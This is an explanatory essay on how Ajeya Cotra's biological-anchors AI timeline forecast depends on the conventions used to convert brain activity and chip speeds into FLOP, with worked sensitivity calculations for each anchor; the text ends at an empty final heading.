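# How much AI timeline forecasts depend on the way brain activity is converted into computer operations

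## What is a compute-based timeline forecast, and where does a brain estimate enter it?

A compute-based timeline forecast is an estimate of when some advanced form of artificial intelligence will arrive. The forecaster estimates how many arithmetic operations a computer would have to perform to produce such a system, and then when somebody could pay for that many. The best-known example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report Ajeya Cotra wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Nobody has built the system in question, so nobody can measure how much computation that would take. Cotra therefore started from the human brain, which at least shows that general intelligence is possible with a finite amount of computation.

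A brain does not add and multiply numbers the way a computer chip does, so using it as a starting point requires deciding how many computer operations a given piece of neural activity is equivalent to. Reasonable methods can give answers that differ by a factor of ten or more. Whether a difference that large matters for the forecast year depends on how the forecast is structured.

### The basic terms

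A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures the total number of operations a project uses, while FLOP/s measures how many operations a chip or, on these estimates, a brain performs per second. The numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 1e15 is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. Each factor of ten is one order of magnitude. A chip or brain that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds (about 32 years) performs 1e24 FLOP.

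A neuron signals by sending out a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which passes to other neurons across junctions called synapses. One spike arriving at one synapse is a synaptic event. Cotra uses a range of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses in a human brain, each receiving 0.1 to 2 spikes per second.

The machine counterpart of the brain is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, which correspond loosely to synapses. In a simple network, each parameter accounts for about one multiplication and one addition every time the network processes an input, so doubling the number of parameters roughly doubles the computation needed to run it.

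Running a network takes far less computation than training it. During training, developers run the network on many examples and adjust its parameters a little after each batch, so they repeat the computation of running it many times. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, went through 300 billion tokens (pieces of words) in training, which Cotra equates with about 100 human lifetimes of non-stop reading. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, took about 1e23 FLOP.

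### What the forecast asks

The forecast's target is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra pictured a single trained model, copied and put to work everywhere, that would raise the rate of economic growth about tenfold. She split the forecast into an estimate of the FLOP needed to train such a model with 2020 algorithms and an estimate of the year in which a developer could afford to train it.

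The output is the date when a training run becomes affordable, which Cotra uses as a stand-in for when transformative AI appears. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she said this gave her something concrete to put a median on, and that there were reasons to expect transformative AI both earlier and later than that date.

AI also needs data, ideas and people, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that published a visual summary of the forecast, gives two reasons for focusing on computation. First, many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough computing power to run them at scale. Second, the computation used in training runs had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithms had become only 44 times more efficient since 2012. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the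 44 comes from image recognition alone, but the gap is so wide that even a large correction would not close it.

Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary for lay readers, was more worried about the assumption, because a developer who can pay for the computation still has to find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the right task, which could prove prohibitively hard. He also listed ways around the expense, such as writing part of the system by hand or combining many specialised systems, and on balance he thought the forecast was more likely to be too late than too early.

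### How much computation training would take

The first half of the forecast is harder because there is no trend to extrapolate. Cotra used six biological anchors, which are quantities from biology that serve as first guesses at the computation needed for training. One is the total computation of a human life, and another is that of all animal evolution. For the other four, Cotra started from a model about as computationally powerful as a brain and estimated how much experience it would take to train it.

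The amount of experience depends heavily on what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped or hurt. This takes about a second when the task is predicting the next word, but might take months when the task is mastering a new field of science. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She split the range into three to get three neural network anchors that differ only in horizon length.

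| Anchor | First guess at the cost of training | Median (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation of one human brain from birth to about age 32, with a large allowance for less efficient machines | about 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The cost of training a roughly brain-sized model when feedback takes from one second to 17 minutes | about 1e31 | 20% |
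| Genome | The cost of training a model that runs on brain-like computation but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (about 750 million) | about 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same as for the short horizon, when feedback takes from 17 minutes to about 12 days | about 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same again, when feedback takes from about 12 days to 32 years | about 1e38 | 15% |
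| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans | about 1e41 | 10% |
| None of them | More than any anchor suggests | no estimate | 10% |

The figures are those of Cotra's own text; Epoch AI gives slightly different medians and swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.

The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, and each is the middle of a wide distribution. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* puts the spread of the combined distribution at more than twenty orders of magnitude. A factor of ten looks small compared with that, but a consistent error could still shift every estimate in the same direction.

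The weights are judgements, which Cotra calls debatable and dependent on intuitions that differ from person to person. She thought it about 90% likely that as much computation as evolution used, or less, would be enough, since AI had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with vastly less. She thought it about 80% likely that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough. She gave the medium horizon the largest weight because she expected human feedback, and the practice of breaking long tasks into short ones, to shorten a horizon of months to hours or days.

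The lifetime anchor received the least weight because transformative AI would probably already exist if it took so little compute. A human lifetime comes to about 1e24 FLOP, only ten times the AlphaStar run, which cost around a million dollars. If that kind of money were enough, some company would presumably have spent it already. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 1e23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP. This correction and the allowance for inefficient machines together raise the lifetime anchor to as high as 1e28 FLOP.

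### When someone could afford it

Almost none of this was affordable at 2020 prices. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP, which she considered optimistic. At that rate, the short-horizon median would cost $100 trillion. Karnofsky estimates that training a model ten times the size of a brain on tasks lasting days to months would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

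The second half of the forecast is about how that price comes down to something a developer could pay. Three things change over time, and Epoch AI summarises the assumptions Cotra made about each:

- Hardware gets cheaper. The price of a given amount of computation halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude in all.
- Developers spend more. After 2025, the budget of the largest training run doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. The ceiling draws on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
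- Algorithms improve. The computation required for a given result halves every two to three years, up to a limit that differs from anchor to anchor.

The condition for an affordable training run in year *t* is then a comparison of two quantities:

S(*t*) × H(*t*) × A(*t*) ≥ R

Here S is the largest budget in dollars, H is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, A is how many times more efficient algorithms have become since 2020, and R is the requirement with 2020 algorithms. The product on the left is effective compute, the computation a developer can buy after adjusting for better algorithms. If R is ten times larger, the product must also be ten times larger, so the resulting delay depends only on how fast S, H and A grow, and those growth rates are unrelated to the brain.

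*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* reports that Cotra, by her own account, spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending. When she circulated the draft as *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned readers that the particular numbers were "very much in flux" and that she had concentrated on the structure.

### The dates that came out

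R is a distribution, so the forecast gives a probability for each year. As effective compute grows, it exceeds more of the possible requirements, and the share it has exceeded by a given year is roughly the probability that transformative AI is affordable by then. Epoch AI reports probabilities of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The curve could not reach 100% because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in the 10% of cases where every anchor is too low.

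In August 2022, Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to about 2040 (Stein-Perlman 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). By 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible, although he credited the forecast with foreseeing the current AI boom. The original model is still the best one for studying how a unit convention affects a forecast, because its steps are explicit enough that anyone can change one number and see how the result changes.

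### Where the brain estimate enters

The number to change is the computation of a human brain, which Cotra puts at about 1e15 FLOP/s. It appears at the very start of the requirement half and nowhere in the affordability half. From there it splits into two branches:

```
HUMAN BRAIN: about 1e15 FLOP/s
  |
  |-- times 1e9 seconds of growing up --> lifetime anchor
  |
  |-- times 10 --> model at about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second
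                     |
                     |-- parameters in proportion --> short, medium and
                     |                                long horizon anchors
                     |
                     |-- parameters = genome bytes --> genome anchor

WORM-SIZED NERVOUS SYSTEMS: about 1e4 FLOP/s each --> evolution anchor

All anchors, weighted --> requirement R
R against effective compute, year by year --> forecast
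```

In the second branch, a subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person would in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to process three or four words. This measure lets Cotra compare the model with a brain even when the model runs a thousand times faster than a person thinks.

Cotra multiplied by ten to allow for the possibility that the network designs of 2020 were less efficient than the brain. This factor is a judgement based on qualitative considerations, and its effect is about as large as that of the conventions at issue here. It would be odd to treat the 1e15 as exact while allowing a tenfold margin in the next step.

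Five of the six anchors depend on the human brain figure, and together they have 80% of the total weight. The evolution anchor doesn't use it, because Cotra assumed that the average ancestor over that period had a nervous system about as powerful as a nematode's. Nematodes are small worms, and the best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses. Cotra still had to convert synapses into operations to estimate 10,000 FLOP/s for that nervous system, so this anchor also depends on a convention about units.

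For the human figure, Cotra drew on Joe Carlsmith's study of the computing power needed to match the brain. The figure of 1e15 FLOP per second is based on the number of synaptic events per second and the number of FLOP for each event. For example, 3.3e14 synapses that each receive one spike per second give about 1e15 FLOP/s if each event counts as 3 FLOP, and ten times as much if it counts as 30.

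## Do the conventions cancel when computer hardware is counted the same way?

The brain estimate leads to a requirement in FLOP, and the price of hardware determines how many FLOP a dollar buys. Dividing the requirement by the price gives a cost in dollars, and the FLOP drop out. A convention that multiplies both numbers by the same factor therefore can't change the cost, or the year in which somebody can pay it. Putting a factor *k* on both sides of the affordability condition gives

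S(*t*) × *k*H(*t*) × A(*t*) ≥ *k*R

which is true in exactly the same years as before. Spending (S) is in dollars and algorithmic gain (A) is a ratio, so neither depends on how anybody counts operations. Only a mismatch between R and H moves the date.

### Counting a multiply-accumulate as one operation or two

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition to a running sum. Almost all the computation in neural networks consists of these steps. A multiply-accumulate is also a natural way to describe a synaptic event, in which the synapse scales the incoming signal by its strength and the receiving neuron adds the result to its other inputs. Whether to count this as one operation or two is only a matter of convention.

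Chip makers count a multiply-add as two operations. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* notes that tensor cores, the circuits NVIDIA adds to its chips for deep learning, perform only fused multiply-adds, although NVIDIA states their speed in FLOP per second. Its V100 chip has 640 tensor cores, each of which completes 64 multiply-adds per cycle of a 1.53-gigahertz clock. That makes 63 trillion multiply-adds per second, which NVIDIA lists as 125 trillion FLOP/s. A brain estimate that treats a synaptic event as a multiply-add but counts it as one FLOP is therefore too low by a factor of two when combined with hardware prices based on NVIDIA's figures.

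A small example of Cotra's shows what happens when the count changes everywhere at once. She estimated the cost of training a model to master a new video game as quickly as a person does, using a model somewhere between a bee and a mouse in size:

training FLOP = F × L × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second (1e11), L is the effective horizon length in seconds (3,600, or one hour of play), and P is the number of parameters (3e9). The last part, 1,700 × P^0.8, is the number of horizons' worth of experience the model needs. The total is about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at 1e17 FLOP per dollar.

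| | Two operations everywhere | One operation everywhere | One on the brain side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per subjective second | 1e11 | 5e10 | 5e10 |
| Operations per parameter per subjective second | 33 | 17 | 33 |
| Parameters | 3e9 | 3e9 | 1.5e9 |
| Operations for the training run | 2e25 | 1e25 | 6e24 |
| Operations per dollar | 1e17 | 5e16 | 1e17 |
| Cost | $200 million | $200 million | about $60 million |

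The middle column describes the same training run with a different label. In the last column, the smaller brain figure leads to a model with half as many parameters, which also needs less training data. Halving the count therefore reduces the computation needed for training by a factor of about 3.5.

The second row is easy to forget. Cotra gets the number of parameters by dividing the model's FLOP by about 30, a typical ratio of FLOP to parameters in existing networks. Someone who recounts the brain and the hardware but doesn't change that ratio still gets half the parameters, and a cost of about $115 million. Her cut-off at 1e23 FLOP would also have to change, because it too is a count of machine operations.

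### Why precision is more than a label

Precision is the number of bits a machine uses for each number. Reducing it reduces the work done, since an 8-bit multiplication takes less work than a 32-bit one, unlike changing how a multiply-accumulate is counted, which affects only the count.

The standard 32-bit format uses one bit for a number's sign, 8 for its scale and 23 for its digits. *Brain Numbers* (2026) describes bfloat16, a 16-bit format, as the default for most large-scale AI training. Bfloat16 keeps the 8 bits for scale but has only 7 for digits, so it covers the same range as the 32-bit format with about 2.4 decimal digits of precision instead of 7.2. The older 16-bit format, half precision, uses 5 bits for scale and 10 for digits, according to NVIDIA's *What's the Difference Between Single-, Double-, Multi- and Mixed-Precision Computing?*.

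If the strength of a synapse holds only a few bits of information, then 8-bit or even 4-bit arithmetic might be enough to run a model of it. Training needs more precision because each step changes a parameter by a tiny amount. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1 and the update is lost. Developers avoid this with mixed precision, which typically means multiplying in 16 bits and keeping the running totals in 32.

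So precision cancels only if the forecaster prices the hardware at the precision the requirement assumes and that precision is good enough for the training run. Knowing how many bits a synapse stores doesn't establish that the precision is good enough for training.

### How far the speeds of one chip differ

The choice matters because chip makers publish a different speed for each format. NVIDIA's figures for the V100 and the later H100 are below, with the number of chips that would match a brain at 1e15 FLOP/s if they ran at full speed.

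| Chip and arithmetic | Rated FLOP/s | Chips per brain |
|---|---|---|
| V100, 32-bit | 1.6e13 | 64 |
| V100, 16-bit on tensor cores | 1.25e14 | 8 |
| H100, 32-bit | 6.7e13 | 15 |
| H100, "TF32" on tensor cores | 4.9e14 | 2 |
| H100, 16-bit on tensor cores | 9.9e14 | 1 |
| H100, 8-bit on tensor cores | 2.0e15 | half a chip |

Most of the thirtyfold difference between the slowest and fastest H100 figures comes from the type of circuit used rather than the number of bits. Moving from general-purpose circuits to tensor cores gives a factor of about seven, and moving from TF32 to 8-bit numbers on the tensor cores gives another factor of four. This split is approximate because TF32 stores numbers in 32 bits but drops some of the digits before multiplying. Attributing the whole difference to precision would overstate the likely gain from the next cut in bits. NVIDIA's later Blackwell chips add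 4-bit arithmetic at roughly twice the 8-bit speed.

Carlsmith makes a comparison of this kind in *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, the short summary of his study. He puts a V100 at up to about 1e14 FLOP/s and about $10,000, so the chips to match a brain at 1e15 FLOP/s would cost about $100,000. But a V100 can reach 1e14 FLOP/s only with 16-bit numbers on its tensor cores. At its 32-bit speed, the chips to match the same brain estimate would cost over $600,000.

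### Which precision the price of computation assumes

Cotra's 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar is based on an assumed utilisation of about one third, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the hardware side of her forecast. This means that a chip in a real training run averages about a third of its rated speed. The shortfall is mostly due to time spent waiting for data from memory.

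Rental prices from the period give a good idea of the precision. Cloudmaven's *Compute power in the cloud* lists an hour on a V100 at about $3 on demand, and at $0.61 to $0.93 if the customer lets the provider interrupt the work. At one-third utilisation, a dollar then bought:

- between 5e16 and 2.5e17 FLOP with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores
- between 6e15 and 3e16 FLOP with 32-bit numbers.

Cotra's price almost certainly assumes 16-bit arithmetic. Her figure of 1e17 FLOP per dollar is well within the 16-bit range and three times the best 32-bit figure. The cost of buying a chip also supports this, though less clearly. A $10,000 V100 that ran for three years at a third of its rated speed would deliver about 4e17 FLOP per dollar in 16-bit and 5e16 in 32-bit, excluding the cost of servers and electricity.

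The 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain should therefore also be 16-bit operations. If a faithful substitute for a synaptic event needed 32-bit arithmetic, a V100 would be about eight times slower than forecast. If 8-bit arithmetic were enough, any chip that supports it would be twice as fast as forecast.

Utilisation can also cause a mismatch. The brain estimate counts the spikes that actually arrive at synapses, so it should be compared with the computation a chip actually performs, not with its peak capacity. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a shorter version of the forecast, notes that Epoch AI puts the 2023 price at 1e18 FLOP per dollar, without allowing for utilisation. That looks like a tenfold improvement in three years. Price-performance growth of 1.32 times a year explains a factor of 2.3, and leaving out a utilisation of one third explains a factor of 3. Together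 they explain a factor of about 7, and the difference in accounting is the larger of the two.

The growth rate of H also depends on the format. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* uses 32-bit speeds for 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, the same rate as in Cotra's forecast. For the 91 chips with a usable 16-bit figure, the doubling time was about 2.3 years, a difference that is not statistically significant. A forecaster can therefore combine a 16-bit price with a 32-bit trend with little error, as long as the two formats keep improving at similar rates.

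AI Impacts got much more varied results from its separate price series. Epoch AI reports their doubling times as 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 3.0 years for 16-bit and 1.8 years for 16-bit fused multiply-adds. Over twenty years, the slowest rate gives a 23-fold improvement and the fastest gives 2,200-fold. Epoch AI distrusts the fastest rate because it comes from nine data points. Another reason not to extrapolate it is that tensor cores were a one-off gain and going from 32 bits to 4 takes only three halvings.

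Some hardware comparisons let the number format vary. When The Next Platform, a trade publication, compared several generations of NVIDIA chips on price, it used each chip's best case across number formats, types of circuit and methods that skip zeros. This is reasonable for a buyer who wants to know what a new chip can do. In a forecast, however, it makes every new format count as cheaper hardware, even though it is an open question whether the computation estimated for the brain could be done in that format.

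### Counting the same gain twice

Lower precision is already part of the price decline that Cotra forecast. *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks down her estimate of how hardware might become about 144 times cheaper over some twenty years:

- a factor of 3 from better transistors
- a factor of 6 from chip designs suited to deep learning, such as low-precision arithmetic and faster links between chips
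- a factor of 8 from cheaper production, as slower progress lets manufacturers spread their costs over more years and more chips.

She considered these hardware estimates "unusually unstable". Since her 2020 price already seems to assume 16 bits, the sixfold gain has to come from formats below 16 bits and the other design changes. Updating the model's starting price to an 8-bit one without changing the future gains would count the step from 16 bits to 8 twice.

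A single gain can also be counted twice, once as hardware progress and once as algorithmic progress. Suppose a laboratory switches a training run on V100s from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic and, in the ideal case, finishes in an eighth of the time. One analyst records eight times as many FLOP per dollar and includes the gain in H. Another measures algorithmic progress by the chip-hours needed to reach a fixed result and includes the same eightfold gain in A. Multiplying H by A then gives a 64-fold increase in effective compute, although the actual gain is eightfold.

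Measuring algorithmic progress in operations avoids counting the saving from shorter numbers twice, because a laboratory performs the same number of multiplications at either precision. The 44-fold gain in image recognition that Cotra relied on is a fall in computation, so it shouldn't include that saving. But a forecast that combines an operation count for algorithms with a 32-bit price series, such as Epoch AI's, omits the eightfold saving entirely.

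*Transformative AI and Compute* treats algorithmic efficiency as independent of hardware, which allows a forecaster to multiply H by A. Low precision fits this assumption poorly because a chip may offer a fast 8-bit format years before researchers find a way to train a large model in it. If the 8-bit run needs a fifth more steps to reach the same result, the gain is 1.7-fold instead of twofold. It is cleanest to count the faster arithmetic in H and the extra steps as a loss in A.

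### Whether the inefficiency allowances can absorb a mismatch

Cotra's allowances for inefficient designs, tenfold on the size of the model and a thousandfold on the lifetime requirement, are rough judgements. Whether they make a twofold or eightfold unit error negligible depends on where they came from.

An error in the conversion cancels if the allowance for less efficient artificial designs comes from comparing machines with animals. In an invented example, a network that runs at 1e12 FLOP/s performs about as well as an animal whose brain runs at 1e11. Artificial designs are then ten times less efficient, so a human-level model needs ten times the human brain's 1e15 FLOP/s, or 1e16. If the conversion from synapses overstates every brain tenfold, the animal's brain really runs at 1e10 and the human brain at 1e14. The network is then a hundred times less efficient than the animal, and the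 human-level model still needs 1e14 × 100 = 1e16 FLOP/s. The error cancels only if one conversion is right for both species, as Cotra assumed when she estimated the size of a mouse brain.

Her tenfold allowance is only partly of this kind. She did check the framework against animals. It implied that the models of the time should be much less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was not obviously wrong. A factor of two, and perhaps even eight, could go unnoticed in such a loose comparison.

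The thousandfold allowance on the lifetime anchor is different. Cotra gave several reasons for it:

- Models train on far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. AlphaStar had about 10,000 lifetimes of it.
- In the neural network anchors, a larger model also needs more data, so a tenfold increase in size raises the training cost about a hundredfold.
- Human-made artefacts tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts, according to a brief investigation by the researcher Paul Christiano.
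- Babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physics that a model would have to acquire.

None of these relates to how a synaptic event is converted into FLOP, and she chose three orders of magnitude "somewhat arbitrarily". If the brain figure is ten times too high, the lifetime requirement is also ten times too high, with or without the allowance.

A unit error shifts the whole distribution in one direction, however wide the distribution is. The requirement is uncertain, since an arbitrary factor of a thousand can't be expected to be accurate to within a factor of ten, and Cotra gave this allowance a spread of about five orders of magnitude. But that spread covers errors that could go either way, so it doesn't correct for a unit error.

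Even an allowance derived from animals cancels the effect of the convention only if it is recalculated when the brain figure changes. Someone who lowers the brain figure from 1e15 to 1e14 FLOP/s but keeps the tenfold allowance gets a model of 1e15 FLOP/s. Applying the same correction to the animals would have raised the allowance to a hundredfold and kept the model at 1e16 FLOP/s.

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* removes both the allowance and algorithmic progress. It argues that by the time laboratories can afford as much raw computation as nature used, their algorithms will probably be about as good as nature's, so the two corrections cancel. Cotra told its author that this was a reasonable assumption. Removing both also avoids the risk of counting better algorithms twice, once as progress and again as a smaller allowance. But the answer then depends directly on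 the brain figure, and the only protection against a unit error is the range of scenarios, which runs from a hundred times more efficient than the brain to a hundred times less.

A commenter on that post avoided converting synapses into computer operations by starting from the GPT models. Based on how well they performed, with GPT-3 at about 1e11 FLOP/s, the commenter guessed that human-level AI would need something like 1e13 FLOP/s, not 1e15. This guess does require a view about how far GPT-3 was from human level.

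## How does a factor of ten in the brain estimate change the lifetime, genome and neural network anchors?

A unit error that affects only the brain side of the comparison doesn't cancel, and its effect on the requirement depends on the anchor. If the brain estimate rises from 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s while the price of hardware stays the same, the lifetime and genome anchors also rise tenfold. The three neural network anchors rise about 63-fold, because in Cotra's model a larger network also needs more training data.

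### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor starts from 1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP. The number of seconds doesn't depend on how synaptic activity is converted into FLOP, so a tenfold change in the FLOP/s estimate changes the result tenfold. A brain running at 1e16 FLOP/s performs 1e25 FLOP by age 32, while one running at 1e14 FLOP/s performs 1e23, about what the AlphaStar run used.

Cotra makes no assumption about the size of the model here, so the brain figure enters only once.

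### The formula behind the other four

For the genome and neural network anchors, Cotra uses the formula from the video-game example in its general form:

training FLOP = F × L × K × P^α

As before, F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, L is the effective horizon length (H in Cotra's notation) and P is the number of parameters. For a transformative model, F is about 1e16. K and α, which were 1,700 and 0.8 in the example, describe how much experience networks of different sizes need. An α of 0.8 means that a model with ten times as many parameters needs 6.3 times as much experience. (Cotra's printed working has 1e11 where P should be, but her answer of 2e25 FLOP comes out only with 3e9 parameters.)

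The brain estimate always enters through F. What separates the genome anchor from the neural network anchors is whether it also enters through P.

### The genome anchor

For the genome anchor, P comes from the size of the genome. Each base pair is one of four letters and so carries two bits, which makes the whole genome about 750 million bytes. Cotra assumes one parameter per byte. Changing the estimate of the brain's operations doesn't change P, so multiplying F by ten multiplies the training FLOP by ten.

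Using one parameter per byte is a unit convention, since it assumes each parameter takes up 8 bits. With one parameter per base pair, P would be four times larger and the requirement would be 4^0.8, or about three, times larger. With 16-bit parameters, P would halve and the requirement would fall by a factor of 1.7. Both changes are small compared with the other uncertainties in this anchor.

A model running at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second with only 7.5e8 parameters would perform about 13 million operations per parameter every subjective second, whereas ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100 per parameter each time they process an input. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a model quickly. She argued that if compact designs were easy to find, researchers would already be using them to save computation. She found it more plausible to treat the genome as a guide to how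 many long-horizon lessons an ordinary large network needs. On that reading, the genome anchor still changes almost in proportion to the brain estimate, as long as the long-horizon lessons account for most of the computation.

### The neural network anchors

For the neural network anchors, Cotra derives the parameter count, P, from F, the model's FLOP per subjective second. She reasons that a typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input (a forward pass), and that 0.1 to 10 passes per second should be enough. She bases the second range on how often synapses fire, how fast people read and speak, and how fast they react (about a tenth of a second for a fighter pilot). Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters.

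She settles on a ratio of about 32, which gives 3e14 parameters. This is towards the lower end of the range because she expects developers to keep the parameter count down in order to need less data. Putting P = F/32 into the formula gives

training FLOP = L × K × F × (F/32)^α = (L × K / 32^α) × F^(1 + α)

With α at 0.8, the requirement grows as F^1.8, so a tenfold increase in F multiplies it by about 63. Cotra rounds this to about two orders of magnitude. The short, medium and long horizon anchors all change by the same factor because horizon length only multiplies the result.

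The table below follows the calculation from the synapse to the training run. It assumes 3.3e14 synapses and one spike per second at each, both within the ranges Cotra cites, and a horizon of 32 seconds, the middle of her short range. The columns differ only in the number of FLOP per synaptic event.

| | 3 FLOP per event | 30 FLOP per event | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic events per second | 3.3e14 | 3.3e14 | 1 |
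| Brain, FLOP/s | 1e15 | 1e16 | 10 |
| Model, FLOP per subjective second | 1e16 | 1e17 | 10 |
| Parameters | 3e14 | 3e15 | 10 |
| Horizons of experience | 7e14 | 4e15 | 6.3 |
| Training FLOP | 2e32 | 1.4e34 | 63 |

The first total is about twenty times Cotra's median for the short horizon, 1e31 FLOP. She used distributions for K and α, and their central values evidently imply less data than her video-game example does. A commenter on her 2022 post *two year update on my personal ai timelines* puts her median data requirement at 22 trillion points. Multiplying 1e16 by 32 and by 2.2e13 gives 7e30, close to her median. The discrepancy doesn't affect the 63-fold ratio as long as α is 0.8, because K is the same in both columns.

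### Does a costlier synapse mean more parameters?

The fourth row of the table is open to question because the model in the second column has ten times as many parameters, even though both columns describe a brain with the same number of synapses. Cotra treats parameters as broadly analogous to synapses, and notes that 3e14 is slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain. If the analogy kept the parameter count at 3e14, the second model would perform 320 FLOP per parameter per second instead of 32. It would need no more data than the first model, and training it would take 2e33 FLOP, ten times the total in the first column.

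The right increase depends on what the additional operations do. If a synapse is so complex that an ordinary network needs ten artificial connections to imitate it, developers have to train the extra parameters, so the 63-fold increase is right. If the operations come from updating the same synapse in finer time steps, the network reuses its parameters and a tenfold increase is closer. A pure recount adds no parameters. Cotra's model nevertheless raises the factor to the power 1.8 in every case, unless the user also changes the ratio of 32.

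Animals don't seem to follow the data rule either. According to *What a Compute Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff*, humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, but their lifetime learning lasts only one to two times as long. The exponent above one comes from experiments on artificial networks. It is reasonable to apply it to a machine that developers train in the usual way, but evidence from brains doesn't independently support it.

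### What the 2022 scaling result changes

The 0.8 value for α also has a weaker basis than it did in 2020. Cotra based it largely on work by Kaplan and colleagues from that year. As she explains in *two year update on my personal ai timelines*, the 2022 Chinchilla result from Hoffmann and colleagues showed that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. That makes α equal to 1, so training FLOP grows as F squared, and a tenfold change in the brain estimate changes it a hundredfold.

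*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* reports that measured exponents differ widely between kinds of data, and suggests that many of the measurements are wrong, even though expert teams made them. It describes Chinchilla as the most careful large-scale measurement for language. An exponent of 2 is therefore better for a language model, but the right exponent for a model with a horizon of months is less clear.

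The choice between 1.8 and 2 makes little difference for small unit errors:

| Change in the brain figure | Lifetime and genome anchors | Neural network anchors, α = 0.8 | Neural network anchors, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (one operation or two per multiply-accumulate) | 2 times | 3.5 times | 4 times |
| 8 times (32-bit or 16-bit speed of a V100) | 8 times | 42 times | 64 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 63 times | 100 times |

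Some commenters on Cotra's update question whether brain size is the right starting point. One argues that an animal can't easily double its experience, because that would take a longer life or faster neurons, so evolution may have built larger brains than would be needed if data were easier to get. A much smaller model with more data might then match a person. Another commenter replies that model size multiplied by training time matters most, and that the larger model would still learn faster from anything new. If that product is what matters, the relevant quantity is the total computation of a lifetime, which again changes in proportion to the brain estimate.

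### The cut-off at budgets already spent

These responses describe Cotra's distributions before she ruled out requirements below 1e23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to 1e27. The reduction gets smaller as the requirement rises, so 1e24 FLOP keeps a quarter of its original probability, 1e25 keeps half and 1e26 keeps three quarters. She then rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

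This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from about 1e27 to about 1e28 FLOP. The short horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the others lost less than 5%.

The cut-off is based on how much compute real training runs use, so it doesn't change with the brain estimate. If that estimate falls tenfold, the lifetime distribution shifts down and more of it falls below the cut-off and is removed, so the median of what remains falls by less than a factor of ten.

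A simplified calculation shows roughly how much the cut-off reduces the effect of a tenfold change in the brain estimate. Suppose the lifetime requirement follows a bell curve over powers of ten, with a median of 1e27 and a standard deviation of 3.5 orders of magnitude. Cotra's cut-off then removes about 30% of the distribution and raises the median to about 2e28. If the brain estimate is ten times lower, the cut-off removes 39% and the median falls by a factor of only 3.3. If it is ten times higher, the cut-off removes 21% and the median rises by a factor of 4. Cotra's real distribution is wider and has a longer right tail, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show that the cut-off weakens the effect in both directions, and more so when the estimate falls.

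The medium- and long-horizon anchors hardly change. Even if the medium-horizon median fell 63-fold, from 3e34 to about 5e32, it would still be more than five orders of magnitude above the top of the cut-off.

### Wide distributions and small changes in probability

A wider distribution reduces how much a shift in the median changes the probability that a given budget is enough, though the median shifts by the same amount. On a bell curve as wide as Cotra allows for the lifetime anchor, with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, a budget equal to the median has a 50% chance of being enough. Raising all the requirements tenfold lowers that chance to 42%, and raising them 63-fold lowers it to 36%.

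The exponent also affects how uncertain each anchor is. If someone's uncertainty about the brain figure spans two orders of magnitude, it contributes two orders of magnitude to the spread of the lifetime anchor and 3.6 to the spread of each neural network anchor. Uncertainty about the brain therefore accounts for part of the very wide range of Cotra's neural network estimates.

### The average response

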